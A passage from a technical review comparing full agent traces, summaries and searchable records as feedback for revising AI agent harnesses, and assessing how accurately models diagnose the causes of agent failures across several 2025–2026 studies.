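Even a full trace may be incomplete, because the harness can shorten a tool's output before the model sees it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of operating-system activity. The harness truncated results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, this shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window.

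This kind of cut removes whatever comes last. In the shortened results, a field near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls, and a later field in 4.7%. Faults that started a new process appeared in the early field, and the agent identified 40 to 55 out of 60. Faults in programs that were already running appeared only in the later field, and it identified 0 to 24 out of 60.

That gap doesn't prove that the missing data caused the errors, so Sehgal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on faults that started a new process. The agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with intact results. It named the culprit in all 15 runs when the harness cut the results, and in all 15 when the researchers also reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the culprit's entry. The culprit was active enough to appear in other tables too. But the median number of tool calls rose from 53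 with intact results to 68 with the ordinary cut and 76 with the reversed fields. Missing information may therefore add work before it reduces accuracy. On a larger recording with a less conspicuous culprit, the agent was right in three of six runs with intact results and none of five with cut results.

In another set of runs, 98 of 554 sub-agents passed on no findings, and the model that wrote the verdict treated them as if they had found nothing. The study covers one harness and one model, but two of the seven agent frameworks surveyed also cut tool output by position. A designer who wants complete traces for later revision has to save each tool's original output separately from the text the model received.

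### Comparing runs to find what was lost

ACON looks for harmful omissions by running an agent on each training task twice, once with its full history and once with summaries that replace the history when it gets too long. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Select the tasks that the agent completed with its full history but failed with summaries.
2. Give both histories to a language model. Ask it to find where the runs diverged and which facts the summaries omitted or distorted.
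3. Combine these reports, have the model write five new versions of the summariser's instructions, and keep the one that works best on a subset of the training tasks.
4. Look at successful runs with the new summaries, identify the information the agent didn't use, and shorten the instructions' requirements accordingly.

On AppWorld, the original instructions asked for an account of progress and a list of completed work. The revised ones also asked for a table of values such as access tokens, a list of pending actions and reminders about past errors. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as both agent and summariser:

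| Agent's history | All 168 tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.0% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 16.1 |
| Summaries, original instructions | 43.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 24.0 |
| Summaries, after step 3 | 51.2% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 20.9 |
| Summaries, after step 4 | 56.5% | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 22.8 |

The final summaries match the full history on average, but they gained seven easy and medium tasks and lost six of the 63 hard ones. With GPT-5 Chat, the final summaries also did worse on hard tasks, at 33.3% against 47.6% for the full history. Hard tasks are longer and probably depend on more details from earlier steps. The agent also took about 40% more steps with the final summaries than with its full history, perhaps because it had to look things up again.

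Step 4 caused another loss by adding a rule to replace long access tokens with the placeholder "<token>" unless the agent would need the exact text. In a published example, the summary contains the placeholder even though the agent still has calls to make in the same app.

Comparing the two runs is a sensible way to look for omissions, but it may not explain the improvement. When Kang and colleagues showed the model only the failed runs, accuracy after step 3 was 50.6% instead of 51.2%, a difference of one task. Step 1 also selects some tasks by chance. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time with either kind of history, it will pass with the full history and fail with summaries 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Repeating each run would remove many of these tasks.

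Agents sometimes do better with summaries than with their full history. The worked example suggests this would happen when the model reading the history is weak or the history is very wordy. On AppWorld, the summaries from step 3 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 35.7% to 42.3%, but those from step 4 lowered it to 32.7%. On WebVoyager, where an agent reads long descriptions of web pages, GPT-4.1 completed 35.7% of 70 tasks with its full history and 48.6% with ACON's summaries.

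### Deleting old tool outputs instead

A simpler way to shorten a history is observation masking, which keeps the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder. Tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a system for fixing software bugs. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-agent to compare masking with model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified. Both methods kept the last ten turns intact. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

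| Acting model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

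Masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder, did about as well as summarizing them in four of the five set-ups and better in the other, and it was usually a little cheaper. Only Gemini with thinking showed a statistically significant change from keeping the full history, and it did worse with both methods.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a smooth summary hides the signs of a failing attempt, so the agent continues when it should stop. They did not test this explanation, and with Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead. In a test on 150 tasks, adding a critique of the agent's work to each summary made the runs even longer and did not raise the number of solved tasks.

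These results come from one system and one kind of task. They also come from working agents, which can rerun a command if they need the deleted output, while a revising model usually can't. Masking would still preserve some details that summaries lose, including the agent's exact commands, their order and how many times it repeated them. But it deletes evidence that appears only in a tool's response. In the flight example, a masked trace would show that the agent typed `03/04` but not that the website interpreted it as 3 April.

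## Experiments comparing summaries with full traces

The flight-booking example suggests that a summary works better than a full trace when the reader usually misses the decisive line in the trace, and worse when the reader usually finds it. Experiments with real models have had mixed results. A revising model that could search full traces produced much better programs than one that had only summaries. But models that had to choose between finished attempts, or reuse an old attempt on a related task, did better with summaries.

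### Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues published Meta-Harness in March 2026. Its revising model is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and it works with a folder for every harness tried so far. Each folder contains the harness's code, scores and traces. Together the folders hold far more text than the agent can read at once, so it uses ordinary commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given string, and `cat`, which prints a file. Each round has three steps:

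1. The agent searches the folders, decides which failures to address, and writes one or more new harnesses.
2. Code runs a quick check and rejects any harness that doesn't work at all.
3. Code runs the others on the search set, a fixed group of tasks, and saves the results in new folders.

GEPA has a rule for choosing which candidate to revise, but Meta-Harness leaves the choice to the agent, which can start from any earlier harness. In a ten-round run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41% of the files contained code, 40% traces and 6% scores.

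Lee and colleagues estimate how much feedback one evaluation generates in Meta-Harness and in six earlier methods. Three of the earlier methods, Feedback Descent, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, are like Meta-Harness in using a language model to improve programs or other text over many rounds.

| Method | Content of the feedback | Tokens per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Earlier solutions and their scores | 2,000 |
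| GEPA | Reflections on traces | 8,000 |
| Feedback Descent | A comparison of two versions, with comments | 12,000 |
| TextGrad | Comments on the current version | 15,000 |
| AlphaEvolve | Earlier programs and their scores | 22,000 |
| TTT-Discover | Part of the previous solution | 26,000 |
| Meta-Harness | All code, logs and scores | 10,000,000 |

These figures come from the largest setting in each paper and count the text an evaluation generates, not the text a model reads. GEPA is a borderline case because its revising model reads traces, but only from three short tasks at a time.

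### Replacing the traces with summaries

To test whether the traces matter, Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the search, with and without traces, on a text classification problem. The acting model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new ones. The harness controls which examples are stored and which are shown to the model. Across three datasets, the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The full search produced 40 harnesses over 20 rounds. In all three versions, the revising model could see the code and scores of earlier harnesses.

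| What the revising model had besides code and scores | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat a prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness from the search with traces beat the best one from the search with summaries. Lee and colleagues conclude that access to traces is the most important part of their design, and that summaries may even do harm by removing useful details. The evidence for harm is weak because it rests on small differences between the first two rows. The advantage of traces is much larger, and this comparison is the most direct evidence available on summaries as feedback for revision.

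The same paper includes a control in which the same model wrote variations of the starting harness independently, without feedback from earlier ones. These had a median accuracy of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%, so the summaries produced no visible improvement over having no feedback. Either the summaries contained almost nothing useful or the revising model couldn't use what they contained. We can't tell which, because the paper doesn't describe the summaries' length, the model that wrote them or its instructions. A format that preserves exact values and failed checks, like those in DENSE and CyberEvolver, might have done better.

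Traces may also have helped by showing the revising model the data, apart from any help with diagnosing failures. The trace of a classification episode contains the prompts, and so presumably many of the examples. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected starts its prompt with a list of the valid labels, then shows one relevant example for each label, followed by pairs of similar examples with different labels. A good engineer could come up with this design after looking at the data, without knowing why any earlier harness had failed. This is conjecture, but an experiment could test it by giving the revising model summaries together with a sample of raw examples.

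The accuracies in the table come from the search set, whose tasks guided the revisions. On separate test tasks, the selected harness scored 48.6%, ahead of ACE's 40.9%. Lee and colleagues give no test scores for the searches without traces, so the 15-point gap in median accuracy may be smaller on new tasks. The comparison covers only one kind of task and one revising model, and apparently one search per version. The harnesses in a search build on one another, so 40 of them provide much less evidence than 40 independent runs. Text classification produces the least feedback of the three settings in the paper, so the figure of ten million tokens doesn't apply to this experiment.

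### How the revising model used its records

According to the log of the Terminal-Bench run, the starting harness scored 64.4%. In each of the first two rounds, the revising model combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and the scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the model noticed that both failed revisions included the prompt change. It wrote that the cleanup instructions had made the agent delete files it still needed, restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes. The score rose to 63.3%.

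Three more rounds failed. The model then stopped changing how the agent worked and added a step that lists the installed languages, tools and files before the agent starts, which produced the best harness of the run.

A model without traces could also have spotted the shared prompt change, since that required only code and scores, but the claim about deleted files required traces. The recovery in the third round was about four tasks out of 89, which supports the model's explanation but doesn't prove it.

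With Opus 4.6 as the acting model, the final harness passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of that small gain may not carry over to other tasks. Lee and colleagues checked for overfitting by inspecting the harnesses and searching them for text copied from particular tasks.

A similar system benefited much less from its traces. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) also gave Claude Code access to earlier code, scores and traces, but rewarded accuracy, safety and low token use together. When Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced the traces with bare scores, the overall result fell only from 0.611 to 0.604. They take this as confirmation that traces contain causal information that scores lack, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

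Mukherjee and Tanjim's revising model needed traces less because it also received a written guide for each kind of task. The guides listed useful strategies and common failures from earlier Meta-Harness runs, which they say the model would otherwise have to rediscover from traces. Their search also used smaller models than Lee and colleagues did. Either difference could explain why traces mattered so much in Lee and colleagues' study and so little in theirs, but neither study tested this.

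### Choosing among attempts

The strongest claims for summaries come from Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*. Their aim is to solve one coding task by attempting it many times, and they don't revise a prompt for later tasks. An agent makes 16 independent attempts, and a model then has to pick the best one without seeing the results of the hidden tests. It does so through a tournament:

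1. The model summarises each attempt, recording its main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures.
2. Code puts the 16 summaries into pairs.
3. The model compares the two summaries in each pair eight times and votes for one each time. The summary with more votes goes through.
4. The winners form new pairs, and this repeats until one attempt remains, after four rounds.

Kim and colleagues compared this tournament with one in which the model read the full traces. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and summaries led to better choices in all four combinations. The paper charts the results without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Summaries helped most in the last round, when the easy comparisons were over.

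Their explanation is that full traces are too long and noisy to compare reliably. This is plausible, since Sonnet's attempts on SWE-bench averaged 49 steps and the model had to read two of them together. Comparing summaries in pairs worked better than comparing 4, 8 or all 16 at once, which also suggests that the amount of text matters.

With Sonnet, the attempt selected by the tournament passed on 73.6% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 67.4% for an average attempt, and on 54.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 40.6%. But many individual choices were wrong. When one attempt in a pair had passed and the other had failed, four models picked the passing one 61% to 67% of the time on SWE-bench and 78% to 82% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench is harder because the judge has to predict hidden test results from a partial description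 of a code change, whereas a terminal session often shows whether a command worked.

### Reusing summaries on the same task

Kim and colleagues also use summaries to help the agent try again. After two rounds of the tournament, four of the first 16 attempts remain. The agent then makes 16 new attempts at the task, each in a fresh environment with summaries of those four in its prompt, and a second tournament picks the final answer. The method takes 32 attempts per task.

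A smaller experiment on 100 SWE-bench tasks varied which summaries the agent received. The table gives the average pass rate over 16 attempts per task.

| What the agent received for its new attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original attempts) | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| The summary of one earlier attempt | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| Four summaries chosen at random | 75.1% | 76.9% |
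| Four summaries chosen by the tournament | 78.1% | 79.3% |

One summary barely helped. With four, the agent could compare the attempts and was more likely to have a successful one among them. In one example, Opus had to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. It took the faulty line and the working edit from its summaries, and it installed three missing packages that had interrupted all four earlier attempts. On SWE-bench as a whole, Opus averaged 14 steps per attempt with summaries, down from 41.

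As in DENSE, a summary that contains the answer helps only on the same task. This experiment also did not test an agent that reused full traces. Kim and colleagues write that summaries work better than traces for both selection and reuse, but they compared the two only for selection.

### Whether better summaries cause more successes

Kim and colleagues also claim that the quality of the selected attempts drives success in the new ones. As their main evidence, they sort the 500 SWE-bench tasks by how many of the four selected attempts had passed. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column comes from a constructed example in which summaries have no effect. The agent always has a 0.95 probability of passing each task in one half of the set and a 0.05 probability for each task in the other half, and the four earlier attempts are picked at random.

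| Selected attempts that had passed | Number of tasks | Pass rate of Opus's new attempts | Pass rate if summaries had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 81 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 of 4 | 29 | 33.4% | 5% |
| 2 of 4 | 25 | 55.5% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 39 | 85.4% | 95% |
| 4 of 4 | 326 | 99.2% | 95% |

Useless summaries produce almost the same pattern, because tasks with four successful attempts are mostly easy ones that the agent would pass again anyway. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that good summaries cause success.

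The comparison between random and selected summaries is better evidence, because it uses the same tasks and the same original attempts. Selection added 3.0 points for Sonnet and 2.3 for Gemini. These gains are modest for 100 tasks, especially since all 16 new attempts at a task share the same four selected summaries and so tend to succeed or fail together. A stronger test would give the agent summaries of successful attempts on some tries at a task and summaries of failed attempts on others. Kim and colleagues may already have the data for this, because the random version drew new summaries for each attempt, but they report only averages across tasks.

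Summaries can also make an agent more likely to fail every attempt at a task. With summaries, the number of SWE-bench tasks that Opus passed on all 16 attempts rose from 209 to 350, but the number it failed on all 16 also rose, from 73 to 94. The share of tasks with at least one success fell from 85.4% to 81.2%, and all five models in the study showed a similar drop, of 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

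Some of this harm seems to come from the summaries. Opus had never solved 73 of the 81 tasks in the first row of the table. It had solved the other eight at least once, but the tournament had discarded every successful attempt. With four summaries of failed attempts in its prompt, Opus made 1,296 new attempts at the 81 tasks. Only one passed, on a task Opus had never solved before, so all 128 new attempts at the eight previously solved tasks failed. If each of those 128 attempts had a 1 in 16 chance of passing, about eight would have passed. The true chance was probably lower because the earlier successes were partly luck, but zero is still surprisingly few. The four summaries may have contained the same wrong fix, making the agent less likely to find a correct one that it would sometimes have found without them.

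### Reusing a record on a related task

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, tested whether records of one bug repair help an agent with a related one. The related repairs came from pairs of issues that developers had linked on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first attempted 300 tasks, producing a pool of traces, and then attempted 99 related tasks under five conditions. The traces averaged 25,634 tokens and the summaries 217. Each summary was the closing paragraph that the agent had written in its trace.

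| What the agent received | Tasks solved out of 99 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier records | 26 | $0.79 |
| The trace of the related task | 27 | $0.77 |
| The summary of the related task | 34 | $0.85 |
| All the traces, to use as it wished | 26 | $0.98 |
| All the summaries, to use as it wished | 22 | $0.91 |

The right summary helped more than the right trace, even though the trace contained the same paragraph. The rest of the trace apparently distracted the agent more than it helped. But the difference was only seven tasks, and the agent attempted each task once per condition. Across the full benchmark of 376 related tasks, the right summary raised Sonnet's success rate from 19.7% to 23.4% and the four other models' rates by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues didn't test full traces on the full benchmark.

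The benefit of summaries disappeared when the agent had to find the right record itself. It retrieved the related task's record for 36% of tasks with summaries and 18% with traces, but it solved four fewer tasks with summaries. This is possibly because the agent too easily believed short, confident summaries of the wrong bug, but such a small difference could also be chance.

Many of these tasks are closer to retries than to new tasks. In the full benchmark, the same code change fixed both issues for 113 of the 376 related tasks. An agent's closing paragraph normally describes what the agent changed, so it can come close to giving the answer.

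Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, tested a kind of summary that none of the other experiments used, one written after the new task is known. They collected 623 traces of successful episodes from web and app tasks. They then created 2,391 new tasks by keeping the general procedure and changing details such as people, files and dates. For each new task, the system selected one old trace, and the agent received it in full, as a general summary, or as a note tailored to the task. The note has four parts:

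- The procedure that still applies
- Values the agent must look up again
- Conditions under which the old procedure doesn't apply
- A check to make before finishing

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 62.3% of the new tasks when given tailored notes, 10.7 percentage points more than when given full traces. It also used 48.9% fewer tokens, including those for writing the note. Full traces were much less useful when they were long or when the new task changed more details. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding, where an agent blindly followed the exact commands in a trace from another task and failed.

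Tailoring notes removes the need to decide in advance what to keep. A designer can't tailor notes for a prompt that must serve unknown future tasks, but a summariser could read old traces to answer a specific query from the revising model.

### Searching the traces on demand

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Li, Wang and colleagues, the agent received a whole trace of the chosen episode. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, instead let a model search for the parts it needed. Their system, AggAgent, answers a research question by combining eight independent attempts. The combining model starts with only the question and basic statistics about each attempt, such as its length. It has tools to retrieve the attempts' final answers, search one trace for keywords, read a range of steps in full, and submit its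 own answer.

The model usually retrieves all eight answers, looks for disagreements, and searches the traces for evidence to settle them. It mostly searches by keyword and reads longer passages less often.

Lee, Yen and colleagues compared AggAgent with simpler ways of combining the same attempts. They used three open models (GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5) on six benchmarks. Four benchmarks have questions about specific facts, and two require long answers or reports, which a model grades against a list of criteria. The table shows results averaged over the three models.

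| What the combining model received | Four factual benchmarks | Two long-answer benchmarks | All six | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt, not combined | 44.7 | 24.9 | 38.1 | – |
| The eight final answers | 59.6 | 31.1 | 50.1 | 3.7% |
| Summaries of the eight traces | 60.3 | 26.1 | 48.9 | 41% |
| Final answers and trace excerpts from one keyword retrieval | – | – | 50.7 | – |
| Tools for searching the traces | 62.1 | 36.8 | 53.7 | 5.7% |

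Summaries helped slightly on factual questions but hurt on long answers, where they did worse than the final answers alone. They also took a lot of compute, because a model had to read all eight traces in full to write them. Searching took much less because the model read only selected parts.

In the version shown in the fourth row, code retrieved enough relevant excerpts to fill the model's context window, and the model then wrote its answer without further searches. AggAgent scored three points higher on average and did better with each of the three models. Access to the original text was therefore only part of the benefit. The rest came from letting the model decide what to look for next, though some of it may come from extra reasoning, since AggAgent makes several model calls instead of one.

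Hiding the agents' private reasoning from AggAgent lowered its average score by 0.03 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. Most of the useful evidence was therefore in the tool calls and their results.

Lee, Yen and colleagues also examined cases where at least one of MiniMax's eight attempts was right but AggAgent's answer was wrong. On the two benchmarks with more than three such cases, the model's search missed the decisive passage in about 11% of them. In more than half, the model found the right evidence but misread or ignored it.

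### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so a single comparison between two of them can't identify the reason for their disagreement.

| Study | Task of the model that read the records | How it received the traces | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Choose between attempts at one task | In full | Summaries |
| Zhu and colleagues | Solve a related task | In full, one at a time | Summaries |
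| Li, Wang and colleagues | Solve a task with changed details | In full, one at a time | Tailored notes |
| Lee, Yen and colleagues | Answer a question from eight attempts | Through search tools | Traces |
| Lee and colleagues | Revise a harness | Through search commands | Traces |

How the model accessed the traces could explain all five results. Summaries or notes did better than full traces when the model received the traces directly, but worse when it could search them. Searching the whole pool didn't help in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but there the agent first had to work out which of 300 records was relevant, whereas AggAgent's eight traces all concern the question at hand. The flight-booking example also fits, since a model that can search has a better chance of finding the decisive line.

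Only AggAgent tests this explanation directly. It compared step-by-step search with a single retrieval from the same traces, but the task was answering questions. The explanation remains conjecture for prompt revision, because no experiment covered here has given one revising model full traces in its prompt and another the same traces as searchable files.

Whether a summary is enough may also depend on what the model uses it for. A summary of tests and results may be enough for choosing between two attempts, since the model only has to judge which one probably worked. Revising a prompt requires finding out why an attempt failed, which may depend on an early step that looked routine. This argument is reasonable but untested. It also can't be the whole explanation, because full traces beat summaries in AggAgent, where the model was combining attempts and not revising anything.

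The explanation based on differences between old and new tasks has better support, but it applies less to revision than it first appears. Li, Wang and colleagues showed that old names and values can mislead an agent that reads a full trace during a new task. In Meta-Harness, the acting agent never sees the old traces. The revising model reads them and writes code or instructions, so it can leave out the old values. It may still copy some of them into the new harness, which is why Lee and colleagues searched for text from particular tasks.

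The quality of the summaries could also explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked for summaries of hypotheses, decisions and failures, Zhu and colleagues used the agent's closing paragraph, and Lee and colleagues don't describe theirs. None of these studies compared several kinds of summary as feedback for revision. Such a test could include the step-by-step diagnosis in *EnactOpt*, which records whether the agent saw the result of its last action and whether it used that result properly.

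The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models benefit more from full traces. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only when coding agents improved in early 2026, which suggests weaker models would benefit less. But AggAgent's lead over summaries was largest with the weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash (6.7 points), and smallest with the strongest, MiniMax-M2.5 (3.4 points). Lee and colleagues used only one revising model, so their experiment can't show how the benefit varies with model strength.

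A better experiment would revise the same agent from the same episodes under four conditions: structured summaries, full traces in the prompt, searchable traces, and summaries plus searchable traces. It would repeat each condition several times and score the revised agents on new tasks. The fourth condition, which Agentic Harness Engineering already uses, may be the best compromise.

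## How often the stated cause of failure is the real one

A revising model can read the full trace and still misidentify the step that caused the failure. Test scores don't reliably reveal this mistake, because a revision based on a false diagnosis can still help, as the false rule about logic puzzles did. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore check the diagnosis directly, by comparing it with the task description, annotators' answers, errors that researchers planted, or what the agent does when it restarts from the middle of a failed episode.

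### False reflections that persist

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalysed published logs from Reflexion to look for memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of a failure, then rereads it and acts on it in later attempts.

The ALFWorld logs come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, which had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. On 50 of the tasks it failed at least once and wrote a reflection. For each of these, Dixit and colleagues calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

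RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory frozen when at least half of its reflections after the first are near-copies of earlier ones. Two reflections count as near-copies if a string-matching program rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 tasks, and those tasks took 7.6 trials on average, against 1.5 for the others. This is partly because an agent that keeps failing writes more reflections, so each new one has more earlier ones to match.

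None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen memories mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct task appeared at the start of every attempt. In some other tasks, the agent remembered the destination but named a different object.

A reflection that doesn't mention the task's object isn't always a false diagnosis. "I should look on open surfaces before opening drawers" may be good advice even though it doesn't mention the mug. The tomato reflections are false on any reading, provided that Dixit and colleagues matched the logs to the right tasks. A mismatch between log numbers and game files would also produce a score of exactly zero, and they don't describe checking for one. Their results table adds to the doubt, because it lists all 16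 tasks as unsolved in the original run but also gives the number of trials the agent needed to solve each one, and 12 of those numbers are below ten.

### Removing or replacing the reflections

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the reflections caused failures by rerunning the 16 tasks with the same model and wiping its memory before each attempt. The model solved two tasks in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials when it kept its memory. It failed the other 14 in all ten trials, so they conclude that memory hurt performance on two tasks and that the rest were too hard for the agent anyway.

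The evidence that the reflections did harm is thin. The rerun tasks were chosen because they had gone badly the first time, so a few would probably go better in any rerun. The agent also had no reflections when it failed its first attempt in the original run, so a quick success in the rerun could be luck or the result of a change to the model served under the same name. A better test would run the two tasks many times with the stored reflections and many times without them.

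They also tried to improve the reflections. In one version, the model had to quote a failed step before explaining the failure. In another, ordinary code searched the trace for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, then added them to the reflection prompt. The table includes a rerun of ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o mini, a later model.

| Version | Tasks solved within ten trials | Reflections that named the object | Average RRR |
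|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| Reflections that quote a failed step | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| Reflections based on parsed errors | 3 of 16 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary reflections, GPT-4o mini | 2 of 16 | 100% | 0.53 |

The new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, so the rise from 0% to 86% may overstate the improvement in diagnosis. A model can follow that instruction and still misunderstand why it failed. The one additional solved task is more interesting, although it is only one task in one run. The agent kept following a search route from a different room layout until the parsed error showed that its action had done nothing, and then it looked for another lamp.

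GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so forgetting the task may have been a weakness of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It still repeated itself, and it solved no more tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo did without memory. It wrote its reflections as numbered plans and, in one task, made the new mistake of submitting lines of the plan as actions for nine trials in a row.

### Whether detailed feedback prevents false diagnoses

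Dixit and colleagues suggest that reflections go wrong because the agent learns only that it failed. With no information about which step was at fault, the model writes a plausible cause. A unit test is more helpful, because its output identifies the check that failed. They compared logs from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Feedback after a failure | Cases they count as frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Success or failure | 16 of 50 (32%) |
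| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| WebShop | Success or failure | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HumanEval | Results of unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The explanation is reasonable and fits the WebShop reflections. In the frozen cases, more than half of these reflections described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying whether the size, colour or price was wrong. But the benchmarks differ in many ways besides their feedback. The HotpotQA figure also measures something different, because it counts questions that the agent never answered correctly, whether or not its reflections repeated.

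The four frozen HumanEval problems show that an exact error message may not be enough. In one, the agent wrote nine nearly identical reflections about a search whose bounds didn't update, but never identified the input that caused the failure. Dixit and colleagues then supplied the failing test and the type of error. The agent mentioned the error type in all 18 new reflections, but the number of solved problems stayed at two, because it solved one new problem and failed one it had solved before.

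They report that average repetition on these problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44. The average fell only because the agent solved two of them on the first attempt and wrote no reflections, which counts as zero repetition. On the other two, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

### Detection, localisation and diagnosis

Naming the right object is a very small part of a diagnosis. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, test much more of it. They collected 1,821 failed or imperfect episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores, science experiments and travel planning. Annotators marked the main mistakes in each. A model then answers three questions about an episode:

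1. Detection: does the agent's performance leave room for improvement?
2. Localisation: at which steps did the agent go wrong?
3. Diagnosis: what kind of mistake did it make, and what was the cause?

Huang and colleagues score a localisation by dividing the number of steps in both the model's range and the annotated range by the number of steps in either. If an agent in a text adventure walks back and forth between a yard and an office from step 10 to step 19, an answer of 12 to 21 scores 8/12, or 0.67, and passes their threshold of 0.6. An answer of 14 to 23 scores 6/14, or 0.43, and fails. To diagnose the failure, the model has to recognise that the agent was going round in circles and explain why, and another language model grades the explanation.

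This table gives the results for each question separately. For the diagnosis, the model received the correct steps.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Localisation: average overlap with the annotated steps | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis: right kind of mistake | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis: average grade for the explanation (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

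Detecting a mistake is easy here because nearly every episode contains one, so a model that always answers "yes" does well. When the models had to answer all three questions correctly in sequence, both succeeded on fewer than 30% of episodes. Both models are from 2025, and stronger ones might do better.

The answer key is also uncertain. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotated each episode separately, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main mistakes. Before that, the two models' agreement on the kind of mistake ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A tested model may therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable explanation that the expert didn't choose, so the 30% figure probably understates how often the models give a defensible one.

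Human annotators can agree more closely than this. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked annotators to find the earliest mistake responsible for the final failure, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. Their kappa was 0.91 on customer-service episodes, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on software episodes, which averaged 120. But even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps in an episode to have contributed to its failure.

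### Whether a correct diagnosis helps later

BenchTrace also tests whether an agent avoids a mistake after learning from an earlier episode that contained a similar one. The agent starts the new episode just before the point where the mistake would occur, so it always has the chance to make it. For single-step mistakes, the agent avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases where the model had correctly answered all three questions about the earlier episode, and in 37.3% of other cases.

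Localisation on its own went with worse results. Agents avoided the mistake in 34.6% of cases where the model had found the right steps, against 39.6% of the rest. The first group still includes the cases with a correct diagnosis, which did well, so the cases with the right steps and a wrong diagnosis must have done very badly. Subtracting one group from the other gives the middle row of this table:

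| The model's account of the earlier mistake | Cases | Later mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% |
| Right steps, wrong diagnosis | 382 | about 21% |
| All other cases | about 2,600 | 39.6% |

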